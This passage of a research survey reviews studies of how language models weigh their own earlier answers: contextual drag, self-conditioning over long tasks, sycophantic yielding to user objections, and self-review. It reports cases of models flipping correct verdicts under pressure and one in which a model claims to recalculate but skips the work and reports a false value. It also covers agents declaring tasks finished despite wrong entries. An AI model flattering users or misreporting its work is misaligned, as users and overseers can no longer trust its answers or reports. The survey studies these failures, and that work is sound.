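He and colleagues checked whether other judges would give similar ratings. DeepSeek V3's ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with GPT-4o's, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's had 0.75. Two people who rated small samples reached 0.88 and 0.72. So the ratings don't depend much on quirks of GPT-4o, but agreement between judges doesn't show that they are measuring what the reasoning model believes. The safest conclusion is that a model's reasoning tends to strengthen whatever view its reader started with.

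### Why a model might over-trust its own text

One explanation is that a model learns from text written by people who often had information the model lacked. If a medical article mentions in passing that patients should take a certain drug with food, a model will predict the rest of the article better if it treats this as true. Over many such texts, it learns to treat whatever is already on the page as information about the world. When the model writes the article itself, the line about food may be a guess, which adds no information the model didn't already have, but the model may still treat it as information.

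Instruction tuning could make models give their earlier answers even more weight. Developers train models to write like experts, who rarely say that their previous paragraph was wrong. Expert text is also especially credible, so a model may trust its own answers more when they read like an expert's. This is hard to correct with training because someone writing examples of when to admit ignorance has to know what the model knows as well as what is true.

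The authorship control fits this explanation, since an answer from a model of unknown accuracy doesn't look like an expert's. Armstrong's comparison of base and instruction-tuned models doesn't clearly support it. Instruction tuning left the average effect of the first answer at 9 percentage points in Qwen2.5-7B, reduced it from 15 to 9 in Mistral-7B, and increased it from 7 to 17 in Qwen3-4B. But Armstrong measured how one answer influenced a different question, which isn't quite the same as trust in the original answer.

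The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning models have less of this problem. They should, since developers reward them for reaching correct answers after long stretches of their own text, and noticing mistakes in that text helps them do so. DeepSeek R1 showed less entrenchment than the other models that He and colleagues tested, but seeing its first answer made o1-preview stick to it even more than GPT-4o did.

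Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a model may use its visible answer in place of the evidence that led to it. They compare this to an experiment in which people chose between two options for the direction of a field of moving dots, then estimated the exact direction. Their estimates leaned towards the option they had chosen. Keeping the choice and discarding the details saves effort, which is reasonable if the dots are gone, but the model could still see the whole question about the city.

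A model can also repeat a mistake without deferring to its earlier answer. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (2026) had Qwen3-8B and a larger Qwen3 model answer questions immediately and then again with full reasoning, apparently in separate runs. When the immediate answer was wrong, the models reached the same wrong answer after reasoning 26% to 62% of the time, depending on the model and the set of questions. If the first answer wasn't in the context, the model can't have been deferring to it, and probably repeated the mistake because it was using the same weights.

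Models don't always favor their first answer, either. Shen and Yao also looked at cases in which Qwen3-8B had reached one answer partway through its reasoning and a different one at the end, and had it choose between the two without labels. It chose the later answer more than 95% of the time. When only the earlier answer was right, it chose that answer in 6.7% of cases on one set of questions and never on another. The model may have favored the later answer because it came with more reasoning, or because the model repeated the mistake that had led to that answer.

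Hiding the earlier answer can't fix an error that the model would make again. For such cases, Shen and Yao have three other models answer the question whenever the middle and final answers disagree, without showing them either answer. On a set of questions that require combining several facts, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B from 59% to 66%.

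## What happens to later reasoning when an earlier answer was wrong?

Suppose the agent misread a line of the installation script at step 3 and wrote an analysis that ends in "safe". At step 53 it has both the script and the analysis in its context, so no evidence is missing this time, and it tries to check the analysis against the script. But it may still follow the old analysis, reading the script in the same order and missing the same problem. A wrong answer can therefore damage later reasoning even when the agent is trying to check it.

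### Solving a problem next to a failed attempt

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, measured contextual drag, which is the pull of a failed attempt in the context towards similar errors in the next attempt. They tested 11 reasoning models on eight sets of problems, from competition mathematics to code and puzzles. Each model attempted the problems without any draft, and then with one or two wrong drafts in the prompt. They didn't tell the model that the drafts were wrong, but asked it to check each one, give a verdict on it, and finish with a correct solution.

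| Model and problems | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME 2024 | 51.9% | 17.5% | 21.3% |
| Nemotron-32B, AIME 2024 | 83.8% | 67.5% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA | 57.6% | 34.2% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5, AIME 2025 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, AIME 2024 | 98.8% | 98.8% | 95.0% |

AIME is an American mathematics competition, and GPQA is a set of hard science questions. The strongest models lost little. On AIME 2024, GPT-5 lost less than one percentage point with one wrong draft and 2.5 points with two. The mathematics samples are small, with 10 problems from AIME 2024 and 13 from AIME 2025, because the researchers kept only problems that strong open-weight models solved some of the time.

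Much of GPT-OSS-20B's drop in score came from the instruction to check the draft. When shown a wrong draft, the model scored 17.5% on the AIME 2024 problems with that instruction and 41.3% without it. Nemotron-32B scored about the same either way. So asking a model to verify an earlier answer can lower its score, perhaps because it spends more of its reasoning on the earlier approach.

These results are mostly about visible errors, not self-trust. The drafts came from the three open-weight models that did best on each set of problems. GPT-OSS-20B was never one of them, so none of the drafts in this comparison were its own, and the prompt didn't name an author.

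It also isn't clear that relying on the drafts was unreasonable. When the draft was correct, GPT-OSS-20B scored 73.1% on the same ten problems. If a share *p* of drafts is correct, seeing a draft helps on average when

$$73.1\,p + 17.5\,(1-p) > 51.9$$

which means that *p* has to be above about 62%. The three models that wrote the AIME 2024 drafts solved those problems about 72% of the time, so a randomly chosen draft would probably have helped. The experiment selected the wrong ones. Part of the measured loss is therefore the price of a habit that pays off when drafts are usually right.

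GPT-OSS-20B's own drafts would be right only 52% of the time, which is below the threshold. If these drafts influence the model as much as other models' drafts do, its accuracy should fall to about 46% after one revision and 43% after two, then level off near 39%. Cheng and colleagues did find that GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from round to round when it repeatedly revised its latest answer, while a majority vote over independent attempts became more accurate as the number of attempts grew.

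### Why labelling the draft as wrong doesn't remove its influence

A wrong draft can lower a model's accuracy even when the model has been told that the draft's answer is wrong and so has no reason to trust it. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues stated several times in the prompt, in capital letters, that the draft's answer was incorrect, and told the model not to copy it. GPT-OSS-20B still scored 17.5% on the AIME 2024 problems. The warning raised Nemotron-32B's score from 67.5% to 76.9%, which was still below the 83.8% it scored without a draft. GPT-OSS-120B's score fell from 43.8% to 25.0% when the warning was added.

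On multiple-choice questions of general knowledge, five of the six models tested did better with a wrong draft labelled as wrong than with no draft. This makes sense because ruling out one of four options helps. An AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so ruling out one hardly narrows the search.

The draft also contains a method, and the label doesn't stop the model from following it. Cheng and colleagues measured this with the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. One can draw each attempt as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and the operations where branches meet. The tree edit distance between two attempts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one tree into the other. With the numbers 1, 2, 5 and 8, for example, the draft might be (8 − 2) × (5 + 1), which makes 36. The solution (8 − 2) × (5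 − 1) is one replacement away from that draft, while the solution 8 × (5 − 2) × 1 is several edits away.

Models that saw a wrong draft wrote attempts closer to it than those they wrote without it, even when the prompt labelled the draft as wrong. Removing a line that allowed the models to reuse sound ideas from the draft didn't eliminate the difference. Staying close to the draft isn't always a mistake, as the first solution above shows, but a model that searches mainly near it is less likely to find a solution that starts differently.

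Recognising the error helped some models much more than others. Cheng and colleagues looked separately at the runs in which a model correctly judged the draft to be wrong. In those runs, Nemotron-7B scored 83.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 67.8% without a draft. GPT-OSS-20B scored only 28.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 51.9% without a draft. This comparison favours the models, since a model has probably understood the problem better in the runs where it spots the error.

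### Repeated mistakes and rising confidence

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) constructed conversations in which a user repeatedly asks a question and the assistant gives the same wrong answer each time, without any correction, then recorded the model's next answer. These mistakes reduced the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on problems about geometric shapes by an average of 37%. In three small open-weight models, one earlier mistake reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 10–42%, and five reduced it by 24–62%.

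The more times a mistake was repeated in the conversation, the more often Gemma 2 9B's wrong answers matched it, even though repetition adds no evidence. On GPQA questions, 70% of the model's wrong answers matched the mistake after two repetitions, 90% after five and 99% after ten. With three wrong options, about a third would match by chance. The researchers had picked the mistakes at random from the wrong options, so the model wasn't just returning to errors it would have made anyway.

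The models also became more confident, in that their answers varied less. Nam and colleagues had each model answer the same question 50 times and calculated the entropy of its answers, which is 2 if the model picks the four options equally often and 0 if it always picks the same one. For Gemma 2 9B, entropy fell from 0.86 with no earlier answers to 0.20 after five repetitions and 0 after ten. If an application used agreement between samples as a confidence score, that score would then be at its maximum, because every sample was generated from a context containing the same mistake. Voting can only help here if the samples are generated from contexts without the mistake.

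The evidence is mixed on whether it matters who made the mistake. On the shape problems, a wrong suggestion from the user reduced accuracy by 39%, about as much as the assistant's own mistakes did. On controversial opinions, the three large models abandoned their usual position in 28% of responses when the opposite position appeared as their own earlier answer, and in 18% when it came from the user.

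### Errors on long tasks

Over a long task, small errors add up even if they don't influence each other. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that models do much worse than this. They gave each model a list of words paired with numbers, then named one word per turn and had the model add its number to a running total. Qwen3-32B, answering without extended reasoning, was almost perfect on the first turn, but after 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still error-free.

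The decline could come from the growing length of the context or from the model's own earlier errors. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong.

With error-free histories, the largest models (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new errors they made. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it results from training models to predict the most likely continuation of a text, since the most likely continuation of a history full of mistakes is another mistake. Larger models were better at handling long contexts but no less prone to self-conditioning.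 The difficulty of each step matters too. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that the model could keep an accurate count when it only had to add 1 each time, even where it failed to keep this running total.

In the addition task, Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering had stable accuracy at turn 100 even if every earlier answer was wrong. This seems to conflict with the finding that contextual drag affected models that reason at length. The likely explanation is that the reasoning models in the addition task never referred back to their earlier answers, whereas Cheng and colleagues' prompts made models study a failed solution to the same problem they had to solve. Reasoning may therefore protect a model only from earlier errors it can ignore.

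Evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated agent failures and estimated that 20% resembled self-conditioning in GAIA (general assistance), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). They did not compare these runs with runs that had a clean history. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that in observational data of this kind, a hard task may cause both the first error and the later ones.

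The same paper describes a long run as clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. Suppose that at each step after an error, there is a 10% chance that the run fails and a 10% chance that the agent notices and repairs the error. Half of all errors then end in failure. If the chance of repair is 40%, only a fifth do. But errors can be hard to notice. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that reuse an early mistake, such as a missing filter in a database query, as if it were correct, so their final output can be consistent but wrong.

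### Is deleting the error the cure?

If visible errors cause new ones, removing them should help. In the addition task, Sinha and colleagues let a model see only its most recent turns, and it performed significantly better. But this remedy suits the addition task unusually well because the latest total contains everything the model needs from the past, whereas an agent halfway through a migration needs to know much more about what came before.

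*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) studied six very small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, that called tools such as a calendar or a search function. Keeping a failed call and its error message in the context raised the probability that the model would choose that call again, out of four candidates, from 0.06 to 0.54. About 83% of the effect came from the presence of the call's text, regardless of what the error message said.

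Deleting the failed call and trying again produced more exact repeats than any other method Gumaan tested. Deletion restores the earlier context, and a model that always writes its most likely output does the same thing whenever it has the same context. Telling the model not to repeat the call didn't help either. Of the changes to the text, replacing the call with a description of what had gone wrong worked best, removing 76% of the effect. The copied text influenced the larger of these models less, so it may influence leading models much less.

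More fundamentally, deleting a mistake from the text doesn't undo its effects. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) distinguish an agent's record (everything it sees about its past actions) from the world (such as the actual contents of a database). They froze agents mid-task, edited the record or the world, and had a model continue from there.

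In the first experiment, the agent fills in a grid such as a weekly plan, looking up the right meal or venue for each slot. The experiment used 319 frozen states in which the agent had entered a wrong value. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each continued from every state with four different versions of the record. The wrong value stayed in the grid in all four. Recovery is the share of the next three unfinished or wrong slots that were correct at the end.

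| Record | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Original, with the error visible | 50.1% |
| Original, plus a note with no useful content | 50.6% |
| Original, plus a truthful note giving the correct value | 65.8% |
| Falsified, so that the agent seems to have entered the correct value | 43.7% |

The model did worse with the falsified record than with the original, even though the falsified record contained the correct value and a model that copied what it saw would have done better with it. The record may have made the slot look finished, but that can't be the whole explanation, since nearly two thirds of the loss occurred in other slots, and Pakhomov and colleagues don't know why.

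The truthful note helped mostly by supplying an answer. Of its 15.2-point advantage over the empty note, 11.6 points came from the slot it named. In a separate set of runs, a note that identified the mistake but gave no replacement had no clear effect. The two edits also differed in source as well as truth, because the note came from the user while the falsified value appeared in the agent's own action. Models may be more willing to act on an error that a user points out.

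Such mismatches between the agent's record and the grid also arise without any editing. The frozen states came from a larger set of runs. The agent declared the task finished in 1,074 of those runs, and in 393 of these the grid contained a wrong value that the agent's record confirmed as entered. A summary that reports only "value entered" would pass this error on to the next context.

The second experiment varied the actual outcome of an action as well as the record of it. It used AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, and paused each agent just after it had changed a database, for example by sending an email. The researchers put a receipt in the record reporting either success or failure and, independently, either left the change in the database or removed it. The table shows how often GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then completed the whole task, across 65 kinds of task.

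| Receipt | Change absent | Change present |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28.5% | 48.8% |
| Failure | 45.4% | 38.5% |

A success receipt lowered task success from 45% to 28% when the change hadn't happened, and raised it from 38% to 49% when it had. A model that always checked the database would do equally well with either receipt. These models checked some of the time. After a success receipt, they repeated the request in 53% of runs when the change hadn't happened and in 10% when it had.

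After a false report that a database entry had not been added, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs. The same mistake could mean sending an email twice.

Pakhomov and colleagues repeated the experiment with six more models. In six of the eight models, the benefit of a success receipt clearly depended on whether the change was present. The size of the effect is less certain. The failure receipt included an explicit statement that no data had changed, while the success receipt was often only a confirmation, so the two differed in more than whether they were true. In a similar experiment with the grid tasks, the effect was only 3.9 percentage points, compared with 27.3 in AppWorld.

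### What each remedy discards

Filtering is meant to keep the useful part of a failed attempt. In Cheng and colleagues' version, the model first writes a plan without seeing the draft. It then picks out the draft's steps that are correct and fit the plan, and solves the problem using only those. A model that can't tell which steps are wrong will keep some of them. On problems from the 2025 Harvard-MIT tournament, Nemotron-32B scored 92.0% with filtered drafts, 80.4% with no draft and 67.6% with unfiltered drafts. GPT-OSS-20B gained much less from filtering, scoring 45.8% with filtered drafts and 42.3% with unfiltered ones, and did best with no draft, at 58.6%.

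Training can teach a model to abandon a bad draft. Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on 80,000 examples, half with correct drafts and half with wrong ones. In the examples with a wrong draft, the model identifies the error and then solves the problem from scratch. On the ten AIME 2024 problems, the results were:

| Draft in the prompt | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 17.5% | 40.6% |
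| Correct | 73.1% | 50.6% |

The gain with wrong drafts was much smaller on the other three sets of mathematics problems, at 2 to 7 percentage points, while the loss with correct drafts was 22 to 28 points on all four sets. Even on AIME 2024, the trained model never scored above the 51.9% that the original model reached without a draft. An application would therefore do better to hide the drafts if fewer than about 62% are correct, and otherwise to show them to the original model.

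Nam and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train small models on prompts that contained wrong answers. When mistakes appeared earlier in the conversation, these models were 43% more accurate than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. But the training didn't necessarily make them better at correcting their own mistakes over several attempts.

| Remedy | What it discards | Main weakness |
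|---|---|---|
| Fresh restart | The whole attempt, including its correct steps and the fact that it failed | The model may repeat the error, and its effects remain |
| Filtering the draft | Steps the model considers wrong or useless | It relies on the model's own judgment and at least doubles the cost |
| Training to start again | Much of the benefit of correct drafts | It may do no better than hiding the draft |
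| Describing a failed action without quoting it | The exact text of the action | The evidence comes from very small models |
| Annotating the error | Nothing | Someone has to know the correct answer, and the wrong one stays visible |

The choice between continuing and starting fresh depends largely on whether the mistake has had any effect outside the text. Suppose an agent wrongly wrote that a script was safe. If it hasn't run the script, the application can start a fresh run that inspects the script without seeing the old analysis, and little is lost. If it has run the script and the script deleted a directory, a fresh run that doesn't know this may carry on as if the directory were still there. The application can still leave out the faulty analysis, but it should include an accurate list of what the agent changed, and the agent should check that list against the disk.

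## When its answer is criticised, should a model hold or yield?

Suppose the agent has called the installation script safe, and a user replies, "I don't think your answer is right." The reply gives no reason, so the agent learns only that the user disagrees. How much the agent should doubt its answer depends on how often such objections are correct. Models can stick too firmly to answers already in their context, but they also make the opposite mistake and give up good answers because someone contradicts them.

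### How much contrary advice should count

The geography questions that Kumaran and colleagues used came with advice of a stated accuracy, so one can calculate how far the advice should have moved the model. Suppose the model has confidence *c* in one of two latitudes, and an adviser with accuracy *q* picks the other. Its confidence should become

$$\frac{c(1-q)}{c(1-q) + (1-c)q}$$

This is above one half exactly when *c* is greater than *q*, so an ideal agent keeps its answer as long as its confidence is higher than the adviser's accuracy. If the agent starts with a confidence of 0.8 and the adviser is right 70% of the time, its confidence should drop to about 0.63, and it should keep its answer.

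When Gemma 3 12B couldn't see its first answer, it overreacted to contrary advice, which moved its confidence, on average, 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes's theorem. If its confidence should have fallen from 0.8 to about 0.63, for example, a drop 2.58 times as large would take it to about 0.37, so the model would switch answers. Advice that agreed with the model moved its confidence only 1.095 times as far as it should have.

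| Accuracy of the contrary advice | Confidence below which an ideal agent switches | Confidence at which Gemma 3 12B switched half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Even when told in the prompt that the adviser was only guessing, the model gave up half of the answers it was 77% confident in. Some of this switching was random, because the model also changed some hidden answers when the advice was blank.

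This oversensitivity can coexist with stubbornness because the two have different causes. After the researchers subtracted the boost in confidence from seeing the first answer, contrary advice still moved the model twice as far as it should have. After contrary advice, the model's confidence in its first answer was 0.30 too low if that answer was hidden and 0.086 too high if it was visible. The two biases partly cancelled out when the answer was visible, so fixing only one can make a model worse. If a developer hides the model's first answer so that it will reconsider the question independently, but passes on a user's objection to that answer, the model may overreact to the objection.

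Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may have made models too deferential. But a merely sycophantic model would probably also give too much weight to agreement, and the one they tested hardly did.

### What happens when a user simply objects

Pal and colleagues tested whether models give up their less confident answers more readily. They asked seven models questions about code, general facts, science and mathematics, then replied with a challenge such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect". Their score is +1 if a model always keeps its more confident answers at a higher rate, and −1 if it always does the reverse. Most scores were moderately positive, so the models generally yielded more when they were less sure, though they sometimes dropped confident answers and defended doubtful ones. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini scored highest, while two Gemini 2.5 models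 did no better than much smaller open-weight models. The score doesn't measure how often a model yields overall, so a model that gives up 90% of its confident answers and 95% of its doubtful ones could still get a perfect score.

Newer models differ greatly in how readily they yield. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 240 short moral stories. Each model first judged whether the narrator's action was wrong or acceptable. The researchers then replayed the conversation with and without one extra line from the user, and compared how often the verdict changed. "Are you sure?" and plain insults raised the rate by only 2 to 3 percentage points on average. Firmer objections raised it by about 8 points, and stating the opposite verdict raised it by 12 to 13.

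These averages combine models that behaved differently. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 5 points more often when the user said "I don't think your answer is right". Claude Haiku 4.5 was more sensitive to the objection (22 points) than to the opinion (13 points). Claude Opus 5's verdicts hardly changed, and GPT-6 Astra changed its usual verdict twice in 24,000 replays, both times after "Are you sure?" Across ten of the models, the rankings by sensitivity to opinions and to objections were almost unrelated. A single score for how easily a model gives in is therefore a poor predictor of how it will respond to a particular kind of criticism.

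An opposing opinion swayed the models much more on stories where their own verdicts varied from run to run. This is partly reasonable, since an agent that is 55% sure should switch if a person who is right 60% of the time disagrees. But the opposing opinion also raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate of changed verdicts by 17.5 points on stories where the model had given the same verdict all 21 times, which is harder to justify.

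A moral verdict has no agreed right answer, so Huang and Zhang also gave six models an arithmetic task. The model tracks two counters through many rounds of a simple program and says whether one ends above or below a threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually responded to a challenge by recalculating. It wrote out intermediate values in 15% of replies without a challenge, and in 70–91% after four of the six polite challenges. Of those recalculated replies, 85–94% were correct. An objection made it give up wrong answers more often than right ones, by a margin of 65 percentage points.

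Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, changed right answers more often than wrong ones after an opposing opinion, by 16.5 points, and mostly did so without any visible work. In one replay, the counter ended at 87, the threshold was 93.5, and Haiku had correctly answered "smaller". When the user disagreed, Haiku wrote that it would recalculate, skipped the calculation, reported a value of 94, and switched to "larger". Simply counting changed answers would not distinguish this error from one of Sonnet's corrections.

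Written reasoning can make a model hold on to a wrong answer as well as a right one. Huang and Zhang replaced some of Sonnet 4.6's answers with ones they had written themselves. When a correct answer gave only the final value, challenges made the model abandon it 17 to 32 percentage points more often. When the answer included the full derivation, the increase was only 4 to 6 points. But a derivation with one planted error also reduced the effect of objections to the resulting wrong answer, by 29 to 41 points. The model still rejected the flawed derivation much more often than the correct one. On new versions of the program, the benefit of a correct derivation was no longer clear.

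*Who Flips?* (2026) tested whether models would keep correct answers when given plausible arguments for wrong ones. The models switched to wrong answers more often on moral disputes, security studies and professional law than on mathematics, perhaps because mathematical arguments are easier to check.

Developers have written rules against yielding to pressure alone. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, tells the assistant not to change its stance solely to agree with the user. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 tells the model not to express more or less confidence than it has, and not to give vague answers just to placate people. It also tells Claude to hold to a few absolute prohibitions even against an argument it can't immediately answer, but those are commitments rather than factual claims. The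 rules against yielding to please the user still leave the model to decide whether an objection is right.

### When a second look pays

One response to an objection is to review the answer. This can correct a mistake, but it can also spoil an answer that was right. Let *a* be the model's accuracy before the review, *c* the share of its errors that the review corrects, and *s* the share of its right answers that the review spoils. Its accuracy afterwards is

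$$a + (1-a)\,c - a\,s$$

so the review helps only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *as*. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and corrects 30% of its errors, which adds 6 percentage points. If it spoils 5% of its right answers, it loses 4 points and ends at 82%. If it spoils 10%, it loses 8 points and ends at 78%.

The requirement gets stricter as models become more accurate, because they have fewer errors to correct and more right answers to lose. The table is for a review assumed to correct 30% of errors.

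| Accuracy before review | Gain from corrected errors | Share of right answers it can spoil before the review does harm |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 points | 20% |
| 80% | 6 points | 7.5% |
| 95% | 1.5 points | 1.6% |
| 99% | 0.3 points | 0.3% |

In 2023, Jie Huang and co-authors found that language models often failed to improve their reasoning when they reviewed it without outside feedback. Many researchers took this to mean that models couldn't correct themselves. More recent results depend on the task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models review their own answers, and accuracy or scores pooled across the models rose on every benchmark. Some individual results show how the rule works. The two middle columns are shares of all questions.

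| Model and task | Before | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logical formulas | 75.6% | 17.9% | 0% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 35.0% | 12.75% | 13.25% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, multiple-choice reasoning | 84.0% | 4.0% | 2.9% | 85.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, expert questions | 13.5% | 15.0% | 8.5% | 20.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro corrected a quarter of its errors and changed 3.5% of its right answers to wrong ones. Given its initial accuracy, changing 4.8% would have cancelled out the corrections, so its margin was small. DeepSeek V3.1 changed almost two thirds of its right answers to wrong ones and still improved overall, because so few of its answers were right to begin with.

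Review helped most on the logical formulas, where the model has to choose which statements are true so that the whole formula is true. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Within the reasoning benchmark, review also helped more on tasks whose answers were easier to verify. When there was nothing definite to check, a model could easily change too much. In the word game Codenames, Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

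Stav and colleagues chose tasks on which they expected review to help. They didn't compare review with other uses of the extra computation, such as voting over fresh attempts, so part of the gain may come from having a second try. Their prompts also asked for a review without claiming that the answer was wrong. An objection from a user may make a model more willing to change its answer, which would raise both the share of errors it corrects and the share of right answers it replaces with wrong ones.

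### Can a misleading warning defeat a sound argument?

Sometimes a model rechecks its answer and finds nothing wrong, but the critic has a good record. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, describes an agent that inspects a software library and correctly infers that an attacker could use one of its functions to run forbidden commands. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, but can't point to any error. The warning is mistaken this time, but the agent has no way to know that. The part of the agent that judges whether its conclusions are justified, which Agolli calls its self-assessment, accepts the warning, yet the agent still believes that the function is vulnerable.

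The agent now believes something it judges unjustified. Philosophers call this epistemic akrasia, after the Greek word for acting against one's better judgment. Many consider it irrational, but they disagree about what the agent should change.

On defeat views, a warning that the agent's reasoning may be faulty removes the justification that the code provided for its conclusion that the function is vulnerable. The agent should therefore give up that conclusion, even though its reasoning was sound. Otherwise it could argue that because the function is vulnerable, the warning must be misleading and can be ignored. An agent that reasons like this could dismiss any criticism.

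Titelbaum defends the right-reason view, on which nobody can be rationally mistaken about what rationality requires. On this view, an agent whose inference was sound should keep its conclusion and reject the judgment that the conclusion is unjustified. This is hard to use as advice, because an agent whose inference was unsound would usually think the advice applied to it too.

Level-splitting views let the agent believe both that the function is vulnerable, which the code justifies, and that this conclusion is unjustified, which the warning justifies. The philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio defends such a view, but she still criticises people who ignore credible warnings, because habitually ignoring them leads to more mistakes than habitually yielding to them.

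*Disagreement, question-begging and epistemic self-criticism* (Christensen, 2011) defends Independence, the principle that one should assess an opposing opinion independently of one's own initial reasoning about the disputed matter. The worry behind it is that an agent could otherwise dismiss every criticism. Under Independence, the agent can't argue that the evaluator must be wrong because the function is vulnerable, but it can compare their past records or ask whether the evaluator saw the whole file. The principle therefore doesn't require an agent to give in to everyone. If a user's objections are right no more often than chance, the agent has an independent reason to ignore them.

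I think Independence gives the best guidance of these views, at least when the agent can't check its answer again. It bases the agent's response on things the agent can find out, such as the evaluator's record, while the right-reason view bases it on the point in dispute. But Independence doesn't settle whether the agent has other independent evidence about its own reasoning, and Agolli's argument depends on whether it does.

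### Agolli's argument against the veto

A developer could build the defeat view into an agent by making it withdraw every conclusion that its self-assessment rejects. Agolli calls this rule the veto. The best argument for it is that if warnings are usually right and the agent can't tell the misleading ones from the accurate ones, always giving way produces fewer mistakes than always holding firm. This argument doesn't require defeat views to be true.

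This defence depends on what Agolli calls No Discrimination, the premise that an agent can't tell accurate warnings from misleading ones well enough to do better than always deferring. Lasonen-Aarnio finds something like this plausible for people, because someone who could respond only to the accurate warnings would have to be sensitive to errors they had failed to notice. But an AI agent might have an internal signal of sound reasoning that affects which conclusions it keeps, even though it can't use that signal when it assesses its own reasoning. Agolli calls such an agent dissociated.

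In Agolli's example, an agent receives 1,000 warnings that its reasoning is unsound, of which 900 are correct and 100 are false alarms. It gains a point for each sound conclusion it keeps and loses a point for each unsound one it keeps. An internal signal is present in 95% of the sound cases and 5% of the unsound ones. The agent's self-assessment can't use this signal, but it can use a separate check that the process for keeping conclusions doesn't use.

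| Policy | Sound conclusions kept | Unsound conclusions kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up every conclusion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep every conclusion | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| Keep a conclusion if the signal is present | 95 | 45 | +50 |
| The same, but with the veto | 38 | 1 | +37 |

The self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases. But the veto makes a difference only in the 101 cases where the agent would keep a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects, and the self-assessment is wrong in 57 of these. The agent keeps a conclusion only when its signal suggests that the reasoning was sound, so these cases contain an unusually large share of the self-assessment's mistakes. A critic's good overall record therefore doesn't show that it should have the final say in every disagreement.

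The rejected conclusions still deserve more scrutiny than the others, since 44 of the 101 are unsound, compared with 1 of the 39 approved in the self-assessment. Suppose the agent can check a conclusion before reporting it, that each check deducts 0.2 points, and that the result is always right. Reporting all 101 unchecked would earn 57 − 44 = 13 points. Checking them and reporting only the sound ones would earn 57 − 20.2 = 36.8. Checking the 39 approved conclusions would lower the score, because it would deduct 7.8 points to avoid losing 1.

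Agolli also argues that a conflict between an agent's conclusion and its self-assessment doesn't show which should change. Suppose an auditing agent concludes that a company paid an invoice twice because two entries have the same identifier, although identifiers in that ledger aren't unique. The agent correctly rejects the conclusion in its self-assessment but keeps it anyway, when it should drop it. In the vulnerability case, the self-assessment needs better information. A developer who rewards the agent for removing such conflicts may end up with an agent that approves whatever it already believes when it assesses itself.

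Agolli's alternative is a principle called Comparative Authority. When an agent keeps a conclusion that its self-assessment rejects, it has a reason to examine the conclusion but shouldn't automatically withdraw it. A developer should let the self-assessment force a withdrawal only if there is evidence that this would make the agent better at telling sound from unsound reasoning among the conclusions it would otherwise keep. The self-assessment should also be able to learn from the signal while keeping independent checks. Meanwhile, the agent can keep a belief but mark it as contested, or postpone an action it can't undo.

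The argument doesn't show that agents should stay akratic. If the self-assessment could use the signal, or included data on how often the conclusions the agent kept had proved sound, it would approve those conclusions and the conflict would disappear. Agolli accepts this and recommends giving the self-assessment such information. The example is therefore a reason to measure what a veto would discard before imposing one.

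### Do models have the signal that the argument needs?

Some evidence suggests dissociation, meaning that a model can contain information about its errors that its reports leave out. Agolli cites work by Hadas Orgad and co-authors, who trained a classifier on a model's internal states to detect its errors. On one set of questions, the classifier scored a right answer above a wrong one 85% of the time, compared with 74% when they asked the model itself. Kumaran found similar evidence by comparing answer probabilities with stated confidence.

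But this is information about whether an answer is correct. The argument requires a signal of whether the reasoning was sound, which is different because careless reasoning can reach a true conclusion. Agolli acknowledges that no study has measured a signal of soundness, or shown that one still guides a model after a credible warning.

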